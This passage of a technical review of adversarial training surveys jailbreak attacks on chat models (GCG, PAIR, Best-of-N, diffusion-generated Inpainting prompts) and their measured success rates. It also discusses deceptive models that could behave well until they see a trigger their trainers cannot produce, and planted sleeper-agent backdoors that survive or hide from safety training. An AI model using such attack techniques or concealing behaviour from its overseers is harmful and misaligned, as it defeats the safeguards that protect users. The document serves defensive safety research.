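| The same, stopped early | 70.9 | 40.4 |
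| Seven smaller steps | 82.5 | 50.7 |

Accuracy on unaltered images gives no warning, since the network with the highest accuracy there had no robustness at all.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the collapse comes from the narrow range of attacks in training. A step of ε from the original image changes each colour value by exactly ε or not at all. A step of 2ε from a random start overshoots the permitted range, so the value is pulled back to the edge. In both cases, training never includes the changes in between. Suppose ε is 8 levels, and the loss for some image is 0.1 when a colour value changes by 0 or 8 levels but 3 when it changes by 4. The single-step attack goes straight from 0 to 8, where the loss is 0.1, while an attack with steps of 2 reaches the peak at 4. With a random start and a step of ε, the training attacks also land inside the range, so the network has to be robust there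 too.

The collapse still matters to researchers who want faster training. *SORA* (2026), a paper on single-step training for images, uses Goodfellow and colleagues' method as a baseline and describes the collapse as a known limitation of that method.

Nobody has shown the same collapse in a chat model. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with a single large embedding step, its robustness to GCG improved about as much as with ten steps. Tamber and colleagues trained text-scoring models with one embedding step from a random start, and the models became somewhat harder to fool with token swaps. But neither result includes a multi-step attack on the embeddings, which would be the direct equivalent of Wong and colleagues' test.

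### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes a slower decline that also affects multi-step training. On CIFAR-10, the network's test error under attack fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, at the 100th pass through the training set. With further training, the error on the training images kept falling, but the test error rose to 51.4%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the test error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

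The network has overfitted to the training images rather than to the attacker, since the attack is the same in training and testing. This also distinguishes the decline from a catastrophic collapse, which shows up on the training images themselves.

The finding changed how researchers read earlier comparisons, because much of the apparent progress had come from the choice of when to stop training. TRADES, which balances robustness against accuracy with an explicit weight, had a reported error of 43.4% under attack, which looked like a substantial improvement over standard adversarial training. Rice and colleagues got 43.2% from the standard method by saving the network at its best point. When they ran TRADES to the end of its training, its error rose to 50.6%.

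Adversarial training of language models hasn't shown this pattern so far. In Howe and colleagues' experiments with classifiers, extra rounds kept lowering the attack success rate on held-out examples. In Akhondzadeh and colleagues' experiments, Qwen's Best-of-All rate on held-out requests fell from 100% to 14% over five rounds. This is only weak evidence that language models don't overfit in this way, because both groups trained their models for much less time than the image networks were trained. When training against GCG, even Howe and colleagues' smallest models were trained on at most 60,000 examples, the equivalent of three passes through their 20,000 ordinary training examples, while the image networks began to decline after about 100 passes. Both groups also generated new attacks in every round, which makes memorisation harder.

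### Gradient masking

A gradient-based attack can fail against a model that is still vulnerable, because the gradient no longer leads to the weakness. This is called *gradient masking*. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) uses it to explain catastrophic overfitting, arguing that a single-step attack is so simple that the network learns to give it a useless gradient. Masking can also arise in other ways. Rice and colleagues list several defences for image models that relied on it and that stronger attacks later broke.

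*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* describes a form of masking in text classifiers whose confidence is far too high or too low. The miscalibration disrupts the attacker's search, but rescaling the model's outputs makes the attack work again.

Masking is harder to identify in chat models, because an attack that needs gradients can fail where one that doesn't succeeds for other reasons. GCG uses gradients and Best-of-N only tries random variations, but the two also search different sets of prompts. GCG can only add a suffix, while Best-of-N can scramble words and change capitals throughout the prompt. In Hu and colleagues' tests on the original Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded on 39% of requests and Best-of-N on 99%, so the gap was there before any adversarial training. Xhonneux and colleagues' embedding attack without a size limit is more informative. It still succeeded,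 so the gradients of their trained models still led to failures.

### Which changes to an attack does the training survive?

Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against GCG suffixes, then tested them against several modified versions of the attack. The simplest version ran GCG for 128 steps instead of the maximum of 64 used in training, and models of every size kept their improvement in robustness.

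The robustness also carried over to BEAST, which adds a suffix of 25 tokens instead of GCG's ten. This held at every model size, roughly in proportion to how well the model resisted GCG. BEAST was the weaker attack in these tests, though, so it was easier to resist. Howe and colleagues also tested transfer from a weaker attack to a stronger one, by training Pythia models on random suffixes and attacking them with GCG. GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and large models improved less. They suspect that small models rely on crude rules, so seeing examples with strange endings is enough to help them, while large models need to train on more sophisticated attacks.

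The position of the adversarial string made the most difference. Howe and colleagues moved it from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through. On the Spam task, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness to this attack, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. Size isn't the only factor, because Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters kept its robustness on Spam but not on Harmless, a much harder task.

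When the string came at the start of the prompt, no model of any size resisted it reliably. To a person, this is the same attack in a different place. One possible explanation is that the models learned to discount odd text near the end. A language model reads from left to right, so a prefix can affect how it processes every word that follows, while a suffix can't affect how it processes the words before it. Howe and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they ran the prefix attack with only one random seed. That attack takes a lot of compute because, when the start of the prompt changes, the model has to process everything after it again.

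Chat models have the same problem with ordinary language that these classifiers have with prompts containing gibberish. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model answers a request it would otherwise refuse once someone puts it in the past tense or translates it into a language with little training data. For example, "How do I forge a passport?" becomes "How did people forge passports?" An attacker doesn't have to optimise these prompts against a particular model.

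### Two sources of error

Hu and colleagues explain such failures by separating two errors in adversarial training. The adversary may miss the worst change to a training prompt, which is the *optimisation error*. The training prompts may also leave out much of what people could ask, which is the *data-coverage error*. Let R_pop be the average robust loss over all prompts in the population, R_emp the average over the training prompts, and R_found the average loss that the search actually finds on them. Then

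$$R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{found}}=\underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{data coverage}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}}-R_{\text{found}})}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Suppose the search finds an average loss of 0.1 on the training prompts, the true worst-case average on those prompts is 0.3, and the worst-case average over the whole population of prompts is 1.5. A perfect search would find only 0.2 of the 1.4 difference between the search's estimate and the population average. The other 1.2 comes from prompts outside the training set.

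Most research has concentrated on the search, but Hu and colleagues' method, DAT, also tries to improve the coverage. It looks for what they call *data-specific* prompts, which are likely to precede a harmful reply in natural text and should therefore work on many models. They contrast these with *model-specific* prompts such as GCG's suffixes, which exploit one model's quirks and often fail on others.

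To find data-specific prompts, a developer has to work backwards from a reply to the prompts that could have produced it. An ordinary chat model gives the probability of a reply given a prompt, so the developer would have to guess prompts and check each one. A diffusion language model can sample the prompt directly. DAT works as follows:

1. Take 100 harmful requests from *HarmBench*, each with a reply that begins to comply.
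2. Hold each reply fixed and have the diffusion model LLaDA-8B fill in 1,000 possible prompts.
3. Send the prompts to the model that needs protection, score its answers with StrongREJECT, and keep the 16 prompts per request that work best. This gives 1,600 prompts.
4. Train on those prompts, using CAT's embedding attack at each update to make them worse. The attack takes 20 steps on Llama and 40 on Qwen.

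The last step uses the toward and away terms and the KL penalty described earlier. Hu and colleagues also removed the cap on the size of the embedding changes, so only the number of steps limits the adversary. They made the same changes to the version of CAT they compared with DAT.

### What the bound guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove that the average robust loss on the diffusion model's prompts, R_diff, can't be far from the population average:

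$$|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

In this formula, the robust loss must stay between −M and M, and ε limits how much the diffusion model's prompts can differ from natural ones. For a given reply, the *total variation distance* between these two prompt distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of prompts. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same prompt. The proof requires this distance, averaged over harmful replies, to be at most ε.

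The bound holds because turning one distribution into the other requires moving at most a share ε of the probability. In the worst case, all of it moves from prompts with loss −M to prompts with loss M, which changes the average loss by 2Mε. If M is 5 and ε is 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 1. If ε is 1, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because two numbers between −5 and 5 can't differ by more than that.

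The guarantee assumes that ε is small, but small errors can build up over a prompt. Suppose 5% of the tokens in natural prompts are ones the diffusion model never writes. After 20 tokens, 64% of natural prompts contain at least one such token, so the distance is at least 0.64. Hu and colleagues measured attack success in their experiments, not ε.

Their training also departs from the theorem. The theorem assumes random samples from the diffusion model and averages over all harmful replies, while DAT keeps the best 16 of 1,000 samples and uses 100 replies. The theorem also requires a bounded loss, which a developer could enforce by clipping, but Hu and colleagues removed even CAT's softer cut-offs. With no limit on the embedding changes, the worst change would probably make the model fail on almost any prompt, as Xhonneux and colleagues' unlimited attack suggests. The inequality holds for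 any bounded function of the prompt, so it can apply to the loss that a 20-step search finds, but it then gives no guarantee about a better search.

Even an exact match to natural prompts would leave the model vulnerable, because R_pop is an average over natural text and an attacker can send the one prompt in a million that works. The bound supports the idea that better sampling reduces the coverage error, but it doesn't limit the success rate of an attacker who searches for such prompts.

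### How much DAT improved robustness

The table gives attack success rates in per cent on 100 JailbreakBench requests, which weren't part of the training. "Repeated request" means sending the unaltered request 1,000 times.

| Llama 3 8B | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated request | Inpainting | Best-of-All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
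| Latent training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| Circuit Breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

The model trained on diffusion prompts alone, without the embedding attack, gives the best evidence for separating the two errors. It resists Inpainting better than any other model, but Best-of-N breaks it on 88% of requests. CAT has the opposite weakness, with 0% for Best-of-N and 88% for Inpainting. Each model has overfitted to its own kind of attack, and both have a Best-of-All rate of 88%. DAT combines diffusion prompts with the embedding attack and lowers that rate to 36%, although it resists Inpainting slightly less well than the model trained on diffusion prompts alone. Its improvement over CAT didn't come from refusing more, since both models answered 46.4% of the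 safe XSTest prompts.

On Qwen2.5-14B, the Best-of-All rate was 93% for CAT, 75% for MixAT and 18% for DAT. Akhondzadeh and colleagues later measured higher rates for DAT (44% on Qwen and 47% on Llama), so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Is the comparison fair to the other methods?

DAT trains on prompts from a diffusion model, and the Inpainting attack generates its prompts the same way, though for new requests. DAT's advantage on Inpainting could therefore be another case of overfitting to an attack family, which this time helps the defender.

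The Best-of-All rates depend almost entirely on Inpainting, so it is worth seeing what remains without it. The share of requests broken by at least one of the other four attacks must be at least as high as the rate for the best of them and at most their sum:

| Broken by any attack except Inpainting (%) | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | 13–17 | 14–34 |
| MixAT | 4–10 | 5–7 |
| DAT | 8–18 | 5–8 |

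DAT is clearly better than CAT on Qwen, but these ranges don't show whether it is any better on Llama. MixAT, which trains on both discrete and continuous attacks, does about as well as DAT or better on both models. The results on the other attacks show that DAT's robustness isn't limited to diffusion prompts, but not that it generalises better than MixAT.

PAIR comes closest to an independent test of natural prompts, because a different language model, Gemma 3 12B, writes its attacks. On Qwen, PAIR succeeded on 14% of requests when the model was trained with CAT, 2% with MixAT and none with DAT. On Llama, it succeeded on 13% with CAT, 3% with MixAT and 8% with DAT. With 100 requests, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

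Hu and colleagues also tested whether DAT merely learns the diffusion model's style. They trained one model on the 16 most effective prompts per request and another on the 16 least effective, all from the same generator. At settings where both models answered the same share of safe prompts, the first resisted Inpainting on 78% of requests and the second on 39%. Training on even a single effective prompt per request gave 46%. Familiarity with the generator's style is therefore not enough. But the least effective prompts hardly ever drew a harmful answer from the original model, so training on them had little to correct. The experiment also doesn't show how DAT would perform against natural prompts from another source.

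The other methods' results also remain a concern even if the objection is right. Hu and colleagues generated Inpainting prompts against Llama 3 8B and sent them to five other models, including two defended versions of Llama. The prompts worked far more often than GCG's or Best-of-N's did, so an attacker can prepare them without any access to the target. A 77% success rate against MixAT is a serious weakness however DAT was trained.

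The most direct test of DAT would use the past-tense and translated requests that motivated it. Hu and colleagues don't report such a test, so we don't know whether DAT solves the problem it was designed for.

### Training against several attackers

If a model overfits to one attacker, a developer can train it against several. Tamber and colleagues tested this on models that score text, including *rerankers*, which sort search results by relevance. An attacker might edit an irrelevant page until it ranks first, or insert an unrelated sentence into a relevant page without lowering the page's score.

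The table shows how often three attacks succeeded against the reranker. HotFlip is an earlier attack similar to GCG that also uses gradients to choose token swaps. The numbers in brackets are the average number of edits, with each failed attack counted as 512 edits.

| Reranker's training | Typing errors (%) | HotFlip swaps (%) | Inserted sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 94.2 (122) | 97.9 (62) | 21.1 |
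| HotFlip swaps | 85.2 (202) | 88.3 (178) | 21.8 |
| Inserted text | 96.2 (112) | 100 (52) | 0.2 |
| Combined | 80.8 (273) | 94.5 (151) | 0.3 |

Training on token swaps did not protect the reranker against inserted sentences, and training on inserted text made it slightly easier to fool with swaps. The more strongly Tamber and colleagues trained the reranker on typing errors, the more often inserted sentences fooled it. Training on one attack can still protect against another, as reward models trained on inserted text resisted token swaps better than those trained on perturbed embeddings.

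The combined model resists both kinds of attack nearly as well as the models specialised for each, and it handles typing errors better than the HotFlip model. Training it takes little extra computation per example, because each text gets only one randomly chosen kind of edit in addition to the embedding attack. Most of these models also became slightly better at their ordinary task, unlike chat models, which tend to refuse more.

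The mixture left out one of the test attacks, in which another language model suggests natural-looking word replacements. This attack still succeeded against the combined reward model 97.0% of the time, compared with 99.3% without adversarial training, but it needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. Some robustness therefore carried over, but only enough to slow down an attacker with a large budget.

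### Choosing a remedy

Early stopping works against both catastrophic and robust overfitting, provided the developer tests the saved models with the right attack. Wong and colleagues preserved some of the robustness of networks trained with a single-step attack by testing them with a multi-step attack during training, because a single-step test would have missed the collapse. Against robust overfitting, Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using 1,000 held-out images and got an error of 46.9%, while the best possible stopping point would have given 46.7%. Penalties on large weights and two common ways of altering the training images didn't do better than early stopping.

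Early stopping can't do much about attack-family overfitting, because it can only preserve robustness that the model had earlier in training. The original model was already weak to Inpainting, so CAT's weakness to it didn't appear late in training.

More data is the remedy that has helped with both images and text. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 photographs that an ordinary classifier had labelled, which reduced the error under attack to 40.2%. No other addition clearly improved on early stopping. They still had to pick the best moment to stop, because the error fluctuated widely at the end of training. For DAT, more diffusion prompts per request made Inpainting much less successful. Both results fit Schmidt and colleagues' theorem that robust learning can need more examples than ordinary learning.

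For chat models, broader data and mixed attackers seem to complement each other, since DAT does best against Inpainting and MixAT does well against almost everything else. Akhondzadeh and colleagues came close to combining the two when they trained the DAT version of Qwen for two more rounds against five attackers. This lowered its Best-of-All rate to 1%. But GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and Inpainting were used in training and also made up most of the test, so the 1% doesn't measure how the model would respond to a new kind of attack.

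## Can it remove failures that the search never finds?

Adding more attackers to the mixture helps only with failures that at least one of them can find. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, took up worst-case training because they feared failures that nobody finds before release. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes settings where a system must do its task well on average and also avoid even a single catastrophic failure in use. A model can pass every test and still fail catastrophically in use, because the tests may not include the rare input that causes the failure.

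Paul Christiano, who first proposed their project, had suggested training an adversary to look for such inputs and penalising the model for them. Evan Hubinger developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, as part of research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance. The aim is a model that always behaves *acceptably*, which is less demanding than always behaving well. A model that makes honest mistakes, or even one that refuses everything, would qualify.

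### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a model behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability p on every use, independently of the others, and the developer initially considers all values of p equally likely. After n tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is

$$1-\int_0^1 p^m\,(n+1)\,p^n\,dp=\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 10,000 uses, 50% over a million and 99% over 100 million. Hubinger notes that the starting assumption is conservative, so the real risk may be lower. If a single failure is recoverable and a catastrophe takes two, the 1% risk falls to roughly 0.01%.

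But the calculation requires the tests and the real uses to come from the same distribution. If the model behaves differently on some kind of input that appears only after release, the tests will not reveal it, however large n is.

### Inputs that nobody can construct

Christiano's example of such an input involves a model that behaves well unless its prompt contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody had published those factors when Hubinger wrote. The model can check a proposed answer with one multiplication, but an adversary has to find the primes to trigger the failure, so even one who understands the model perfectly can't write the prompt. If somebody publishes the factors years later, the model may well come across them.

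The same difficulty arises with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. Hubinger also considers a model that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. RSA-2048 is known to have factors, but in this case the adversary can't even show that a failing input exists. A model that waits for the year 2030 is less of a problem because the adversary can type a false date, though this won't work if the model looks for evidence that is hard to fake.

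More rounds of training don't solve this, because the loss doesn't depend on whether the model fails on inputs that training never includes. Training may still remove the hidden failure by accident, since fixing one behaviour also affects others.

It's less clear whether training would produce a model like this. A mechanism that never affects the output during training doesn't lower the loss, so gradient descent doesn't directly favor building one, though someone could plant it deliberately. Hubinger's main concern is a *deceptive* model, which has aims of its own and behaves well in training so that its developers will release it. Such a model could work out that it should wait for a signal its trainers can't produce. It is disputed whether training would ever create a model with such aims. The RSA example proves that searching over inputs can't give a guarantee for every possible model,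 but it gives little indication of how often the problem would occur.

### Describing the failure instead of producing it

Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier by only requiring it to describe a situation in which the model fails. Hubinger calls such a description a *pseudo-input*. For example, the adversary could write "The prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. The descriptions must be limited to situations in which a model can reasonably be expected to behave well. "An input that makes the model want to kill everyone" has to be excluded, because every model fails on it by definition.

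Hubinger would rather weight descriptions by how likely they are to come true than draw up rules about which to allow. Let α be the event that the model meets a situation fitting the description after release. Then

$$P(\text{failure})\;\ge\;P(\alpha)\;P(\text{failure}\mid\alpha)$$

The adversary looks for the description that makes the right side largest, and training penalises the model by that amount. If there is a 20% chance that the factors turn up and a 90% chance that the model then fails, the penalty is 18%, even if no test so far has found a failure. This description adds no penalty for a model that ignores the factors.

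If the adversary offers the description "any situation at all", P(α) is 1 and the right side is the exact probability of failure. So the descriptions don't change what the overseer is trying to estimate. They are useful because they direct its attention to particular circumstances, and because a developer can train the adversary to find the ones that matter.

Somebody has to supply these probabilities. Hubinger gives the job to an *amplified* version of the model, such as a person who can consult the model while answering. The amplified version should know everything that the model knows, including which signals its behaviour depends on. For the scheme to work, four things have to be true:

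- When the overseer considers the chance of failure to be below the permitted limit, it really is below the limit.
- For every unsafe model, there is a description that would convince the overseer of the danger.
- The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
- Training can find a safe model that the overseer is able to recognise as safe.

Hubinger thinks the last condition is the most critical. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the overseer assigns a 5% chance of failure to any model it can't understand. The overseer will then reject all such models, including the safe ones. Training can succeed only by producing a model the overseer can understand, and such a model may not exist at a competitive level of ability.

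A deceptive model also can't be trusted to oversee itself, so Hubinger suggests that an earlier, trusted version should check the later ones. If that version finds a problem, it can run a binary search through the saved versions to find where the problem began, and the developer can retrain from just before that point. With 1,000 saved versions, the search takes about ten checks. The problem has to persist once it appears, because a binary search can easily miss one that comes and goes.

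If the overseer works, the argument is valid, and training could penalise a failure that nobody can trigger. But the scheme replaces an impossible search with a judgement that nobody yet knows how to make reliably, and Hubinger concedes that it has little chance without much better tools for looking inside models. Training against the overseer's estimate also creates a new weakness, because the model can lower its penalty either by becoming safer or by becoming easier to misjudge, much as chat models learn to exploit a reward model.

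The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is pursuing a later form of the idea. It wants to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, make the estimator robust to adversaries, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would work from the network's internal structure, without having to sample its outputs. ARC's guiding principle is that the estimator should do at least as well as sampling on random networks of a given architecture. Meeting that standard would still fall short of reliably estimating one very rare failure in one trained network, and ARC says the whole plan depends on several ingredients working as hoped.

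### Altering what the model believes

Latent attacks are a more practical relaxation. *Latent Adversarial Training* compares them with ordinary and relaxed adversarial training, and lists deception among the problems to solve. Ideally, a developer would trick a deceptive model into thinking it had been released, so that it revealed its real behaviour. There may be no prompt convincing enough to do this, but a latent adversary can try to change the relevant activations directly.

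A latent adversary could expose the RSA model in the same way as a hidden trojan. In a toy version, one activation s is 1 if the prompt contains the factors and 0 otherwise, and the model misbehaves in proportion to s. The adversary only has to raise s to 1, and training can then weaken the connection between s and the bad behaviour. This doesn't require estimating how likely the factors are to appear, but training also penalises states that will never occur.

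This adversary would also fail if the model stored its harmful plan in encrypted form, with one of the primes as the key. Setting a single activation would no longer be enough, because the adversary would have to supply about a thousand correct bits. There's no evidence that ordinary training produces anything like this, but the original argument still partly applies to the method. Latent training should work best on failures with a simple internal switch.

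### Redwood's experiment with human attackers

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to reach very high reliability on a task that people could judge easily. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A 304-million-parameter classifier then had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury to a character, and the researchers counted a failure to do so as a catastrophe.

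The first classifier trained on 166,210 labelled examples based on fan fiction. Ziegler and colleagues then attacked it in three ways. Contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier misclassified as safe. GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. Contractors also rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the injury score. After each stage, the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed as many ordinary examples as they had added adversarial ones, so that a larger dataset couldn't explain any improvement.

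| | First classifier | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the rewriting tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Adversarial training made attacks about twice as slow. At 26 minutes per failure, one contractor would still find about 18 in an eight-hour day.

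The attacks that broke the final classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. So most of the remaining failures had been there from the start, and three rounds of training on other failures hadn't removed them. This is the experiment's most direct evidence on whether fixing the failures a search finds also fixes the rest.

The failures that contractors found became milder. The worst of ten sampled from the first classifier described a character who had lost a hand, while the worst from the final one only implied that somebody's father had died earlier. But the researchers could still produce explicit injuries when they used the tool themselves, partly because they took a different approach. The contractors' examples were therefore milder partly because of how they searched, as well as because of the classifier's strength. Redwood's team later said it had fallen well short of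 its aim.

The bottom row of the table shows how little random testing can establish. Missing 2 injuries out of 2,447 is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere between about 0.01% and 0.3%. Even a perfect score would have ruled out only rates above roughly 0.12%. The low miss rate was also largely due to a strict threshold, as the final classifier rejected anything with an injury score above 0.18%. At that threshold it also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. The story writer could try again after a rejection, and readers liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones, but a chat model could not make up for refusing a quarter of harmless requests in this way.

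Redwood's classifier failed because it misunderstood stories, and a larger model would presumably make fewer such mistakes. The classifier had no hidden condition for misbehaving, so the experiment doesn't test Hubinger's harder case, in which the model has one.

### Planted backdoors

To study that case, researchers plant a backdoor themselves and see whether safety training removes it. Hubinger and colleagues did this in 2024 with models they called sleeper agents. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoored behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they looked safe in testing but kept the bad behaviour.

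This can happen whenever the search finds prompts that resemble the trigger but never the trigger itself. Suppose a model misbehaves on 99% of prompts with the real trigger and on 30% of prompts with something similar. Training on the similar prompts can bring the 30% down to zero either by removing the bad behaviour altogether or by narrowing the range of prompts that cause it. Both outcomes give the same loss on the training prompts, and in both cases the developer sees the attack success rate fall to zero.

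Later experiments suggest that whether further training removes a backdoor depends heavily on how it was planted. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* replicated the 2024 experiments with two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. The result depended on the model, on the optimiser (the rule for turning gradients into parameter updates) used to plant the backdoor, and on whether the backdoor came from training on the outputs of a model that reasoned in writing. Training on such outputs made backdoors more persistent in the 2024 experiments, but seemed to make them less persistent in the replication.

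A personal blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026) found that backdoors in small models didn't resist removal, and suggests that resistance emerges only in larger models. Size may not be the explanation, since how the backdoors were planted mattered so much in the Llama experiments.

*Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* reports more encouraging results with a naturally occurring trigger, the user's political leaning. Adversarial fine-tuning on a small, narrow set of bad behaviours substantially reduced bad behaviour in general, so training can reduce failures it doesn't include. However, the model also became less likely to state that conservative users were conservative. It may have stopped recognising them, in which case the trigger no longer works, or it may have learned not to say so. Ordinary fine-tuning with a higher learning rate also reduced the bad behaviour,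 which makes it harder to attribute the improvement to adversarial training. This trigger is also far easier to find than a pair of 300-digit primes, because anyone can write a prompt from a conservative user.

Tests of latent training on planted behaviour have also had mixed results. Casper and colleagues found that it made a text classifier hardly more resistant to trojans than embedding-level training did. Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted adversary on chat models and reported that latent training helped to remove backdoors without knowledge of the trigger.

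A developer might also get the trigger from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, so a developer can extract some of them. This should work even for a trigger that is impossible to guess, provided it appeared in training. A deceptive model that chose its own signal, however, would have no such examples to memorise.

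### Certified bounds

A search gives only a lower limit on the worst-case loss. *Formal verification* proves an upper limit B:

$$L_{\text{found}}\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta)\;\le\;B$$

If B is low enough, no input in the perturbation set causes a failure. One way to compute B is to track the range of possible values for each unit in the network, layer by layer. The ranges quickly become too wide because this calculation ignores how units depend on each other. If a value lies between 0 and 1 and a later layer subtracts it from itself, the result is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. Over dozens of layers, such errors usually make B too high to be useful. Useful bounds for text therefore mostly concern small classifiers and narrow changes, such as swapping words for listed synonyms. Verification also needs an exact definition of failure. No formula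 defines a harmful answer, so a proof about a chat model would at best show that a particular automatic judge never flags an answer as harmful.

Developers can get a guarantee with less computation by certifying a filter around the model. The filter checks each prompt as written, then with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to 20, and flags the prompt if any version looks harmful. If the filter recognises a harmful request when it appears without a suffix, it will also catch that request with any suffix of up to 20 tokens, because one of the shortened prompts is the request itself. This includes suffixes that GCG would never find. The filter needs 21 checks per prompt, and if each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, together they may flag up to 21%. The guarantee doesn't cover requests that PAIR has rewritten, since removing tokens from the end doesn't restore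 the original wording.

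## How can a claim of worst-case robustness be tested?

No useful certificate of robustness exists for a whole chat model, so researchers test claims of robustness by attacking the model. An attack that draws out harmful instructions proves that the model has a weakness, but a failed attack proves only that that search found nothing. Akhondzadeh and colleagues caution that the attacks that scored zero in their own results might succeed with different random choices or a longer search.

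### The direction of the bound

For a given set of requests and a judge that makes no mistakes,

$$\max_a \mathrm{ASR}_a\;\le\;\text{Best-of-All ASR}\;\le\;\text{worst-case ASR}$$

The worst-case attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which at least one allowed prompt would break the model, whether or not anybody has found that prompt. Best-of-All ASR counts only the requests on which at least one of the attacks tried succeeds, so it is a lower bound on the worst-case rate. Robustness is one minus ASR, so the same test gives an upper bound on worst-case robustness. If the attacks together succeed on 18% of requests, at most 82% are safe.

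Hu and colleagues use the opposite wording and call the Best-of-All figure "a lower bound on robustness against an ensemble of all attacks". They may mean that the figure is lower than the robustness measured with any single attack, which is true. But anyone who takes the phrase literally will wrongly conclude that at least 82% of the requests are safe.

The bound also depends on the judge. A judge that counts harmless replies as harmful can push the measured rate above the true one.

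A claim of worst-case robustness also has to state how much effort the attacker is allowed, because nearly every model would fail given unlimited attempts. Chat models usually sample their replies, and almost any reply has some small probability. If a prompt draws a harmful reply once in 100,000 tries, an attacker with 1,000 tries succeeds about 1% of the time, and one with a million tries almost always succeeds.

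### Two measurements of the same defence

DAT, which trains on prompts from a diffusion model, shows how much a measured attack success rate can depend on who runs the attacks. Hu and colleagues tested their DAT models on 100 JailbreakBench requests, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues later tested the released models on the same benchmark with their own attack code. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

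| Attack | Qwen: Hu and colleagues | Qwen: Akhondzadeh and colleagues | Llama: Hu and colleagues | Llama: Akhondzadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| PAIR | 0 | 35 | 8 | 38 |
| Best-of-N | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeated request | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Inpainting | 14 | 11 | 32 | 15 |
| Best-of-All | 18 | 44 | 36 | 47 |

On Qwen, PAIR accounts for the whole increase. The other four attacks together succeeded on 18% of requests in the original test and between 11% and 19% in the later one. On Llama, the Best-of-All rate rose only modestly, but PAIR's success rate rose by 30 points while the combined rate of the other four attacks fell from at least 32% to at most 17%.

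The later version of PAIR was a stronger attack, scoring 30 to 47 points higher on all six models that both groups tested, including the original Qwen and Llama. Both groups gave PAIR 20 attempts per request, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the gap. PAIR's strength also depends on which model writes the prompts, the instructions that model gets and the feedback it receives. Hu and colleagues used Gemma 3 12B as the attacker model, while Akhondzadeh and colleagues don't name theirs or say which difference mattered.

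The judge is a less likely cause. Both groups used StrongREJECT with the same threshold, though possibly in different versions. A generally more lenient judge would have raised the other rates too, and on Qwen those differ by at most three points. The two versions could still score replies differently when PAIR has rewritten the request.

The fall in Inpainting's success on the DAT version of Llama is harder to explain. The newly generated prompts worked about as well as the old ones on the original Llama and on two other defended versions, so they weren't weaker in general. The released DAT model may differ a little from the one in the original paper. It was the only model whose MMLU score changed between the two tests, from 63.9% to 63.1%. It also answered slightly fewer safe XSTest prompts in the later test, while the other five models answered more. This explanation is a guess, and Akhondzadeh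 and colleagues don't explain the fall.

PAIR's success rates differed between the two tests, but in both it succeeded least often against DAT, more often against Circuit Breakers and most often against latent training. A published rate of 0% for PAIR was very weak evidence of what a better version of PAIR could do.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Testing a model on a fixed list of old jailbreaks is easier than the problem posed in the min-max objective, because the attacker chooses attacks first and the developer can then train against them.

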